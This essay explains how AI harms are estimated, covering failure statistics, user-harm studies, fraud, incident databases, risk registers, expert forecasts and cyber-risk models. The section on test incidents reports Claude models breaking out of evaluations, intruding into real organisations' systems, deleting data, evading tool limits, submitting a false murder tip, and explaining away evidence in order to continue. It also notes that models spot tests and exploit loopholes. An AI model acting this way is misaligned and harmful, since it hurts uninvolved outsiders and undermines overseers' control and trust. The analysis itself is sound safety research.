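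A person's chance of encountering a failure rises with the number of requests they make. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, someone who made 100 independent requests would have a 3 percent chance of at least one failure. Someone trying to cause a failure can also use a program to make repeated attempts. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts on average, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of getting past it at least once, unless the provider notices and closes the account first.

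Tests are also not fully independent of one another. Evaluators might produce 10,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and then making 100 versions of each with different names and wording. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the 10,000 tests provide no more information than 100 would. Even if the model never fails, the evaluators can then rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent, or 30 million people in a billion.

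Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare dangers. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from someone in a mental health crisis, and the model responds badly to a tenth of those requests. That is 10,000 bad responses in a billion requests, but an evaluator who ran 10,000 random tests would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing any. Testing 30 realistic requests from people in crisis instead would raise that chance to 96 percent. Good evaluations therefore concentrate on suspected dangers, but this works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. To estimate how many people are affected, the evaluator must also know how often such requests occur in real use.

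### Signs of suicidal planning and psychosis

OpenAI published estimates of this kind in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the two groups numbered about 1.2 million and 560,000, though they may have overlapped. At the same rates, they would number 1.8 million and 840,000 among today's 1.2 billion weekly users.

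The number of people affected in a year depends on how many are counted in more than one week, which the weekly figures do not show. If 1.8 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the annual number is between 1.8 million, if they are always the same people, and about 94 million, if they are different people every week. A company could narrow this range by following accounts over time.

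Small detection errors can also distort estimates of rare behavior. Suppose a classifier examines a million users, 1,500 of whom are planning suicide. It detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly, so the company would report a rate more than 50 percent above the true one. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

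Even a perfect count of conversations about suicide would not measure the harm that ChatGPT causes. Many people who tell a chatbot about a suicide plan would have made the plan without it, and some may be better off for having told it. The harm depends on how the model responds and what difference its response makes.

In OpenAI's automatic evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated version of GPT-5 gave the responses the company wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The remaining 9 percent can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people ChatGPT failed each week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and they did not represent typical conversations. A response could also fall short of the company's standard without making anyone's situation worse.

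The 0.15 percent figure doesn't show how ChatGPT affects these people. It could be the same whether the model saved many lives, led to many deaths or made no difference. As an invented example, suppose that conversations with ChatGPT prevent one in 500 of the 1.8 million people from attempting suicide and lead one in 1,000 to attempt it. The model would then prevent 3,600 attempts and cause 1,800. It would do more good than harm overall, but it would still harm 1,800 people, and a safer model might avoid that harm while still helping the other 3,600.

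### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for a subtler danger, which they call disempowerment. They mean that talking to the model may leave someone with false beliefs about the world, with judgements that do not reflect their own values, or acting in ways that conflict with those values. Examples include a user who suspects a conspiracy and receives confident confirmation, and a user who asks Claude to write an intimate message and sends it word for word.

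A classifier rated the potential for disempowerment in each conversation. It found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. At these rates, a billion conversations would include about 770,000, 480,000 and 170,000 severe cases. Milder cases occurred in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70.

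These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's, which count users instead of conversations. If the risk were the same in every conversation, a person who had 100 conversations would have a 7 percent chance of at least one with a severe potential for distorted beliefs, but the risk probably varies. Someone who is isolated or in crisis may have many such conversations while most people have none, so the number of people affected could be much smaller than the number of conversations suggests. The harm to each of them could also be greater, because the AI would repeatedly support the same false belief.

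Sharma and colleagues also found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than other conversations. A provider that relied on complaints or ratings to find problems would miss many of these conversations, and one that trained its model to earn high ratings might make them more common. Providers therefore have good reason to examine random samples of conversations even when users seem satisfied.

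The word "potential" matters in these results because the researchers could see only the conversations. In some, they found signs that the user had acted on the model's advice, and some users came back to express regret. That is better evidence of harm than a classifier's rating, but it depends on the user returning and mentioning what happened. If someone ended a marriage after such a conversation and never told Claude, the researchers would not know, and they would have no record of the effect on the spouse or the children.

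## Which harms have fallen on outsiders so far?

An AI provider's records often omit the people its system harms. A fraud victim does not appear in the conversation where a criminal planned the fraud, and the provider may never learn whether it succeeded. Evidence of harm to outsiders comes from police, victims and security researchers and, since July 2026, from AI companies that have searched their own test records. This evidence shows that some outsiders have been harmed, but not how much harm there has been in total.

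Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. In malicious use, someone uses a model to do harm on purpose. In a malfunction, a model gives a wrong answer or takes a harmful action that nobody intended. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, and the main examples are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The 2026 report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition discussed.

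### Fraud and faked sexual images

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message asking for a secret transfer of money. The employee was suspicious, but after joining a video call with what looked like senior colleagues, sent about $25 million to criminals. The colleagues were deepfakes, realistic imitations made with AI. Arup bore the loss, although it had no part in making or selling the software. The evidence that AI made a difference is fairly good, because the message alone had not convinced the employee.

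Individual cases like this are easier to find than reliable totals. Bengio and colleagues consider criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but systematic data on these crimes is scarce, as they note it is for faked intimate images. Victims of fraud often cannot tell whether a voice or a letter came from a machine, and a police report may not record whether it did.

Even a complete list of frauds involving AI would not show how much harm AI had added. Researchers call the harm beyond what people could do with existing tools the marginal risk. Suppose a bank's customers lose $10 million a year to callers who pretend to be relatives, and investigators find cloned voices in cases worth $4 million. If the same criminals could have taken $2.5 million from those victims using their own voices, voice cloning added $1.5 million in losses. The figure would be higher if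 investigators had missed some cloned voices, or if the bank had to pay for extra checks on every customer.

AI can add to fraud even if its messages are no more convincing than a human swindler's, because it lets criminals send many more of them, including in languages they don't speak. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments on influence and manipulation, AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people.

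The link to AI is usually clearer for faked sexual images. People could edit photographs before, but it took skill and time, and many who now make such images would probably not have bothered. The harm falls on the person pictured. A bank may refund a stolen payment and spread the cost among its customers, but humiliation can't be refunded, and a total in money would leave most of it out.

Counting the images would not solve this problem, because a thousand images could show one woman or a thousand, and any number of people could have seen them. Some of the women will never learn that the images exist, and others will know but tell nobody. The EU did not wait for a reliable count before banning systems that make such images, and it did not need one, since the harm in each case was clear enough.

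### Misuse that providers detect

Providers can sometimes catch misuse as it happens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases cover seven areas, including cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams and fraud, and biological misuse.

Smith (2025) reported on an earlier case, which Anthropic called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic said the attackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few before the company stopped the operation. The evidence that AI was involved is strong, because Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions and the model's replies. The evidence of what the victims lost is weaker, because Anthropic cannot see what the attackers later did with stolen information.

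Such cases are a skewed sample. They include only people whom a provider caught misusing a model it monitored. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons both to appear vigilant and to avoid making their products look dangerous.

### Models that broke into real systems during tests

Malfunctions are documented in more detail. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations.

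In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that added a fourth incident and examined why the models had behaved as they did. All four incidents took place during tests of hacking ability, built by an outside partner, in which a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target's computer. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, as is normal in such tests.

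| Model | What happened to outsiders | How the model treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | It kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It downloaded user data in bulk from a company with a name like the fictional target's, and deleted records | It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it |
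| An internal research model | It broke into accounts belonging to unrelated parties | It first concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then realized its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into other parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

The organisations in the table had no part in the tests. Unless someone compensates them, they have to pay to find out what a model took, replace exposed passwords and restore deleted records.

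Logs of the models' actions provide unusually strong evidence of causation, but they do not show which cause mattered most. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have believed its targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation six weeks later, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior until that evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task.

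Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. On that account, correcting either the configuration error or the models' behaviour could have protected the outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 was given internet access deliberately rather than by the same error, and that the model then took a series of unauthorized actions online.

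The three incidents disclosed in July involved six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, where Claude has safeguards and users don't normally tell it to attack something. It is also a poor guide to how likely harm is once a test has been set up with this mistake. When Anthropic recreated the mistaken setup in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent of the time. Harm can therefore be likely in a particular situation even when the average rate is low, and the risk to outsiders depends on how often that situation arises.

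### A false murder tip and twenty visa applications

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access code, and evaded limits on one of its tools. The company judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and notified each agency involved.

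One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

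The direct harm was probably no more than the time police staff spent finding the tip and responding to it. If the tip had got past the spam filter, which neither Anthropic nor the model controlled, it could have taken detectives away from real leads or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The police pointed out that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

Models under test also submitted 20 applications for US visas, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Officials had not processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers discovered the activity. Processing them would have burdened the State Department and genuine applicants waiting in the queue. If Anthropic had noticed the May application at the time, it could have prevented the rest.

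### The cost of a feared attack

In October 2026, the danger of attacks burdened outsiders even where no attack reached them. Much of the burden came from flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws had existed for more than a decade. Researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, but the bugs went unrepaired because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

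The foundation released emergency fixes on 21 October, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes organisations around the world rushing to install them. Others closed their sites. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that government agencies and media organisations were among those responding, and that the downtime was a precaution and did not prove a break-in. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. In Japan, banks and airlines took services offline.

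*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the following 45 minutes and millions by the next day. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed. The attempts alone do not show that anyone was harmed, and some of the traffic may have come from researchers looking for vulnerable sites.

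In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks but no mass exploitation. That may have changed by 4 November, when the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described a new version of the attack that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

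The absence of a disaster does not settle that question. Suppose closing a bank's website for a day costs $200,000 and a break-in would cost $50 million. Closing it makes sense whenever the chance of a break-in that day is above

*200,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.4 percent*

The bank would be right to close even if the chance of a break-in were only 1 percent, and the closures may have helped keep the number of break-ins low. But Germany's cyber agency said the flaws had proved harder to exploit than it expected, so some operators may have taken more precautions than they needed. In either case, the operators lost business and some customers lost access to their bank accounts.

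It is uncertain how much of that cost to attribute to AI. People wrote the faulty code, and PHP's maintainers knew about the problem for two years. AI helped turn an apparently harmless bug into a usable attack, which made the repair urgent. If criminals would otherwise have found the attack first, the emergency was a less harmful way to learn about it, but if nobody would ever have found it, the emergency was mostly a loss. The case fits the systemic channel only loosely, since Bengio and colleagues use that category mainly for jobs and human autonomy. But no misuse or malfunction is needed to explain the closures, which happened because a great many organisations depended on the same software and feared what others could now do to it.

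### Benefits to people who did not use AI

The same episode produced a large external benefit. Anyone who runs a PHP website can install the repair for free, which makes the site's visitors safer even if they have never used AI. Whittaker judges that defenders largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. According to Popular AI, AI also helped them test the repairs. The company that provided the AI could charge the researchers who used it, but not the millions of website visitors who benefited.

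This benefit is as hard to measure as the harm. Break-ins that the repair prevented leave no evidence, so an estimate would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the flaws had stayed hidden, including how soon criminals would have found them. The benefit also depends on how many sites install the repair.

Companies create another kind of external benefit when they publish their own failures. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic then urged other AI companies to search theirs. It also released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it. Every other laboratory can learn from a disclosure, but the company that makes it bears most of the embarrassment. By the usual logic of external benefits, companies will disclose less than would be best for everyone.

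These gains do not help the people who were harmed. A user whose data a model downloaded is no better off because someone else's website is secure. But a government deciding whether to restrict an ability has to consider both the gains and the harms, and a list of incidents includes only the harms.

### Why incident databases cannot give a total

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that tracks incidents through the news. These databases are useful for learning what kinds of harm are possible, since one well-documented case is enough to prove that, but they can't be used to measure how much harm there has been.

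Many incidents go unreported. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip in their records until Anthropic told them. The fourth break-in took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search had missed a set of test records, and staff discovered the omission while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator that was to investigate the incidents. A company that never searches its records will have nothing to report and may look safer than one that does. Laws that require companies to report incidents can help only with those that somebody has noticed.

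After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Statisticians can use two searches to estimate how many cases both have missed. If the first finds *a* cases, the second finds *b*, and *m* cases appear in both, the estimated total is

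*N = a × b / m = 3 × 4 / 3 = 4*

This suggests that no serious incident remains hidden, but the formula assumes that the searches are independent. Both relied on AI to read the records, so they could easily miss the same case. For example, when Anthropic tested new monitoring software that looks for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning, the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The estimate of four also covers only serious cases in one company's records.

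It is not obvious what to count. The September assessment describes four incidents, which took place in seven runs, and the Mythos 5 case alone affected at least 15 systems. The visa applications could be counted as one entry or 20. One database might list several times as many incidents as another only because it divides them up differently.

Incident databases also lack a count of uses. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in one year and 200 in the next, while the number of uses rises from 1 billion to 3 billion. The rate has fallen from one incident in 10 million uses to one in 15 million, so outsiders have suffered more harm in total even though the technology has become safer per use. A reader who saw only the incident counts could not tell whether the technology had become safer or more dangerous. If the press had also grown more interested in AI, some or all of the increase in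 incidents might come from better reporting.

The entries often depend on uncertain judgements about cause. An editor who recorded the Anthropic break-ins in July would have had good reason to classify them as configuration errors. By September, the company itself also blamed the models. In a fraud case, the only evidence of AI may be the victim's impression that a voice sounded artificial. The PHP flaws had several human causes, and AI was involved in both the danger and the repair, so an editor could reasonably record the case as an AI harm, an AI benefit or neither.

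A database of events leaves out dangers that have not yet led to an event. A website operator who closed for a day because of the PHP flaws was harmed, but if nobody attacked the site, there was no break-in to record. The database also does not count an outsider who faces a small chance of a very large loss until that loss occurs, so estimates of larger harms have to rely on forecasts as well as records.

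## How are harms that have not happened yet estimated?

Governments estimate harms that have not happened yet by ranking possible disasters, researchers by surveying experts or breaking an attack into steps, and companies by testing what their models can do. Economists use the resulting probabilities to work out how much prevention is worth. All of these methods rely on judgement, though at different stages.

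### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

A risk register lists things that could go wrong and scores the likelihood and impact of each. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country.

According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst version that is still plausible. They then place the scenario's likelihood in one of five bands (under 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, or over 25 percent) and rate its impact from 1 to 5, taking account of seven kinds of harm. Panels of outside experts review the results. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent over five years.

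The register covers 95 risks, but the government assesses AI by a different method, as a "chronic" risk that does damage over many years. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 such risks. Officials responsible for sudden emergencies must also show how AI could make those emergencies worse, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. In February 2026, a minister told Parliament that the technology department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

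A register helps planners decide what to prepare for, but its scores are too coarse for calculating expected harm. One risk in the 5 to 25 percent band can be five times as likely as another. The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, so a one-in-a-thousand chance gets the same score as a one-in-a-million chance. A bad pandemic and the end of humanity would both get the top impact score of 5, because that score has no upper limit.

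Officials also assess malicious risks over two years, because those threats change quickly, but other risks over five. A 5 percent chance gets the same score over either period, even though it works out to about 2.5 percent a year over two years and only about 1 percent a year over five.

Leaving extreme outcomes out of an estimate can remove most of the expected harm, although it is sensible for a hospital deciding how many beds it needs. Suppose a technology has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The smaller disaster adds $10 million to the expected loss and the larger one adds $100 million. A planner who ignored the larger one as too unlikely would miss ten-elevenths of the expected loss.

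New entries in the register often follow events. The government added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and an attack on water systems after reports of cyberattacks on that sector. Officials have also added many entries for disasters that had not happened, but they can't add risks that nobody has thought of.

### Asking experts for a probability

When there are no past cases to count, researchers can ask well-informed people for estimates. The best-known survey of this kind for AI polled 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to this question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

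The mean is so much higher because some people gave very high answers. Seven answers of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 25 and 70 percent would also have a median of 5 percent and a mean of about 16 percent. The median is the middle answer, but someone who thought each of the seven equally likely to be right should act on the mean, because the high answers might be correct.

The survey asked the question in several versions. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. It would therefore be accurate to report either that the typical researcher thinks catastrophe unlikely or that a large share of researchers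 see a substantial danger.

The choice of respondents can matter even more. Organisers of a public event at Harvard University put an adapted version of the question to their audience. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent band, and the mean was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons for the gap between these answers and those of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend and was not made up of AI researchers, and more than two years of rapid progress had passed. The organisers had also added a phrase about "unimpeded" development and asked people to choose a band instead of writing a number.

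Answer bands alone can distort low estimates. If the lowest band ran from 0 to 20 percent and researchers counted everyone in it as 10 percent, a person who believed the chance was 1 percent would affect the average as much as one who believed it was 10 percent. Nobody can say how much of the Harvard gap came from the bands, the wording or the respondents, because all three changed at once.

The 2023 question also had no deadline. A 5 percent chance is about 0.5 percent a year if spread evenly over ten years, but about 0.05 percent a year over a century. A government deciding how much to spend next year would need to know which period the researchers meant.

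Forecasting panels try to improve on single surveys by asking the same people precise questions repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth round, in which participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, first from any cause and then as a direct result of AI. They also forecast smaller AI disasters and financial losses from cybercrime.

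This definition is clearer than the one in the 2023 survey, but it covers different events. It excludes a disaster that kills 500 million people, which would fall short of the 10 percent mark. It also excludes a future in which AI permanently takes power from humanity without killing anyone, which the 2023 question included. The two sets of answers are therefore not comparable as estimates of the same risk.

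LEAP also gives a way to measure disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in expert forecasts into two parts:

*total variation = experts' own uncertainty + disagreement between experts*

Across all the panel's questions, including many that are not about risk, roughly half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. About half would remain even if the experts resolved every disagreement. Asking ten times as many experts would make the average more precise, but it would not make any of them better informed.

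Even forecasting specialists can misinterpret the wording of a question. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for revising its report after an error about a "metaprediction" question, in which people predict how others will answer. An expert may think an outcome unlikely but still predict that most colleagues will call it likely.

The deeper weakness is that nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against results. Researchers will be able to check LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses within a few years, but forecasters who do well on those questions may not be good at judging an event that has never happened.

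### Multiplying through the steps of a crime

A scenario model replaces one large guess with several smaller ones, some of which have data behind them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, covering crimes from invoice fraud to attacks on electricity networks. Each has the same structure:

*expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success*

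The most detailed example concerns gangs of about ten people who steal and encrypt the files of companies with 75 to 250 employees, then demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the losses these gangs would cause without AI.

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs carrying out this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who do not | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
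| Cost of recovery | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

They put the chance that an attempt succeeds at 6.4 percent. With the most likely values and a loss rounded to $0.8 million, the result is:

*10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year*

A reader can challenge each number separately. To get the figure of ten gangs, for instance, Murray and colleagues started with an estimate of about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers, then narrowed it down by the size of the gang, the size of its targets and its methods. Someone with better police data could replace that figure without changing the others. The researchers also compared the implied ransom income with an estimate of $813 million for all ransoms paid worldwide in 2024, and judged the implied income plausible.

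Multiplying the most likely values understates the expected loss, because the high values are much further from the most likely values than the low ones are. The researchers estimate the average of each range as *(low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6*. If we simplify by treating the low and high figures in the table as the ends of each range, the averages are 13.5 gangs, 229 attempts and a loss of about $918,000. The expected annual loss is then about $182 million. To handle the ranges properly, Murray and colleagues ran simulations that drew values from each one thousands of times.

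#### Adding AI to the model

An attacker has to complete a series of steps, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of ten steps had a 76 percent chance of success, the overall chance would be about 6.4 percent. If AI raised the chance at each step to 80 percent, the overall chance would be about 10.7 percent, an increase of two-thirds. AI can therefore add a lot of risk without making any single step much easier.

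To estimate the effect, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve particular test problems. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons and then answered again. This took so much work that human experts did it for only one of the nine crimes. For the others, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

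In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected harm. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and had also given narrower ranges that left out some large losses. The apparent fall may therefore be due more to the estimation method than to AI.

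For the one crime that both groups assessed, human experts expected a much larger increase than simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups roughly agreed on the chance of success at each step but disagreed on the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the dollar amounts, perhaps because these have no upper limit as probabilities do. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and this disagreement supports that advice.

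The models also leave out factors that could raise or lower the estimates. They assume that criminals can make full use of the AI and that defenders do not improve their own defences in response. The loss in the ransomware example covers the company's costs, but not those of a patient whose clinic has lost its records. The researchers acknowledge that experts find it hard to estimate extreme losses by intuition, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

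Multiplying the current number of attackers by an expected increase does not work for a crime that does not yet exist. If no amateur hackers now attack nuclear facilities, for example, the result is always zero. Somebody has to guess how many would start once AI made such attacks possible. Murray and colleagues say that completely new threats need a different approach.

### Comparing people with and without a model

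Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to what people could already do. A trial can measure it more directly than expert opinion can. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task. One group is allowed to use the model, and the other has only existing tools, such as a search engine. The difference in success between the groups is an estimate of how much the model helps. For biology, researchers can use a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one.

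Suppose 5 of 50 volunteers succeed with a search engine and 10 of another 50 succeed with the model. The observed success rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent, but with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. These results are consistent with the model giving no help at all or having a large effect. The researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true increase from 10 to 20 percent.

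AI companies have had to make decisions with this kind of uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. The tests had not shown such help, but the possible effect was too large to ignore. When a harm could kill many thousands of people, it is reasonable to act on the upper end of the interval before the central estimate is confirmed.

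Trials become impractical when success is rare. If one beginner in 1,000 could complete a task without the model and two in 1,000 could with it, researchers would need roughly 23,500 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Yet that doubling could matter a great deal if a million people had access to the model. Researchers can instead study the individual steps, which more people complete, but they have to multiply the results and assume that nothing else would stop the attacker.

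Another difficulty is deciding which tools the comparison group may use. If its members may use last year's AI models, the trial measures only what the new model adds to those. Each new release might raise the success rate by just 10 percent and look harmless, but ten such releases would multiply the original rate by about 2.6. A company assessing its own model has a reason to compare it with the best tools already available, while a government interested in the total effect of AI would also want a group without any AI.

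Murray and colleagues point out that good trials are expensive and sometimes impossible, since researchers cannot recruit a foreign intelligence service to attack real targets with and without AI. Trials can also test only existing models. Their results can help correct experts' guesses about those models, but researchers still have to extrapolate to later ones.

### Testing what a model can do

Testing the model alone is cheaper. An evaluator gives it a set of problems and uses its score to judge what it might do in the world. Murray and colleagues based their estimates on two such sets of 40 problems each: Cybench, which contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws that companies had paid people to find. The best scores they used at the time were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench.

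Taking over a whole network is harder than solving separate problems, so some evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack safely. If a model took over such a network without human help in all 20 of its attempts, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, that would be strong evidence of technical ability. But if nobody was defending the network, the result would not show how often the model would succeed against a real company.

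A faster attack gives defenders less time to notice it. Suppose a security team has a 10 percent chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, and stops every intruder it notices. An attack lasting ten hours would then succeed about 35 percent of the time, while one lasting two hours would succeed 81 percent of the time. Without defenders, both would succeed every time. A test therefore has to include a security team to show whether a model is fast and quiet enough to avoid being stopped.

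A low cost per attack would affect a different part of the scenario model, the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues assumed that this number depends largely on how many hours a gang's members can work, and their simulated experts never found it to be the main source of added risk. If an AI model can do most of the work for a few hundred dollars, attempts could rise much further than they expected. Gangs would still have to choose victims, avoid the police and collect the money, so successful crimes need not rise as fast.

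A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. Success proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. The evaluator may have given it poor tools or too little time, or it may have recognized the test and behaved more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the test.

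Scores also stop being informative once models solve every problem in a test. The scenario models of Murray and colleagues include a setting for an AI that can solve the hardest problems in both sets, but an even more capable AI would get the same score and the same estimated risk. Evaluators then have to build a harder test, and experts have to estimate again what success on it would mean for crime.

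### How much is it worth paying to reduce a small chance of catastrophe?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with a figure that American agencies already use in decisions about road safety and pollution. They value preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what people will give up to reduce small risks to their lives. For a 1 percent risk of death, the calculation is:

*1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person*

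This is more than a year of average American output, which is about $85,000 per person. If the danger were one or two decades away, people could spread the payment over that period by spending 5 to 10 percent of their income on prevention each year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

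Being willing to pay for safety is not enough if the money cannot buy it. Jones therefore adds a formula for how spending reduces the risk of extinction:

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)*

Here *x* is spending and *δ₀* is the risk if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most a share *φ* of that risk, and *α* is how quickly it does so. In the main example, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and half of it is removable. Spending a year's output on prevention would eliminate half of the removable part.

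| Assumptions | Best annual spending, as a share of output | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
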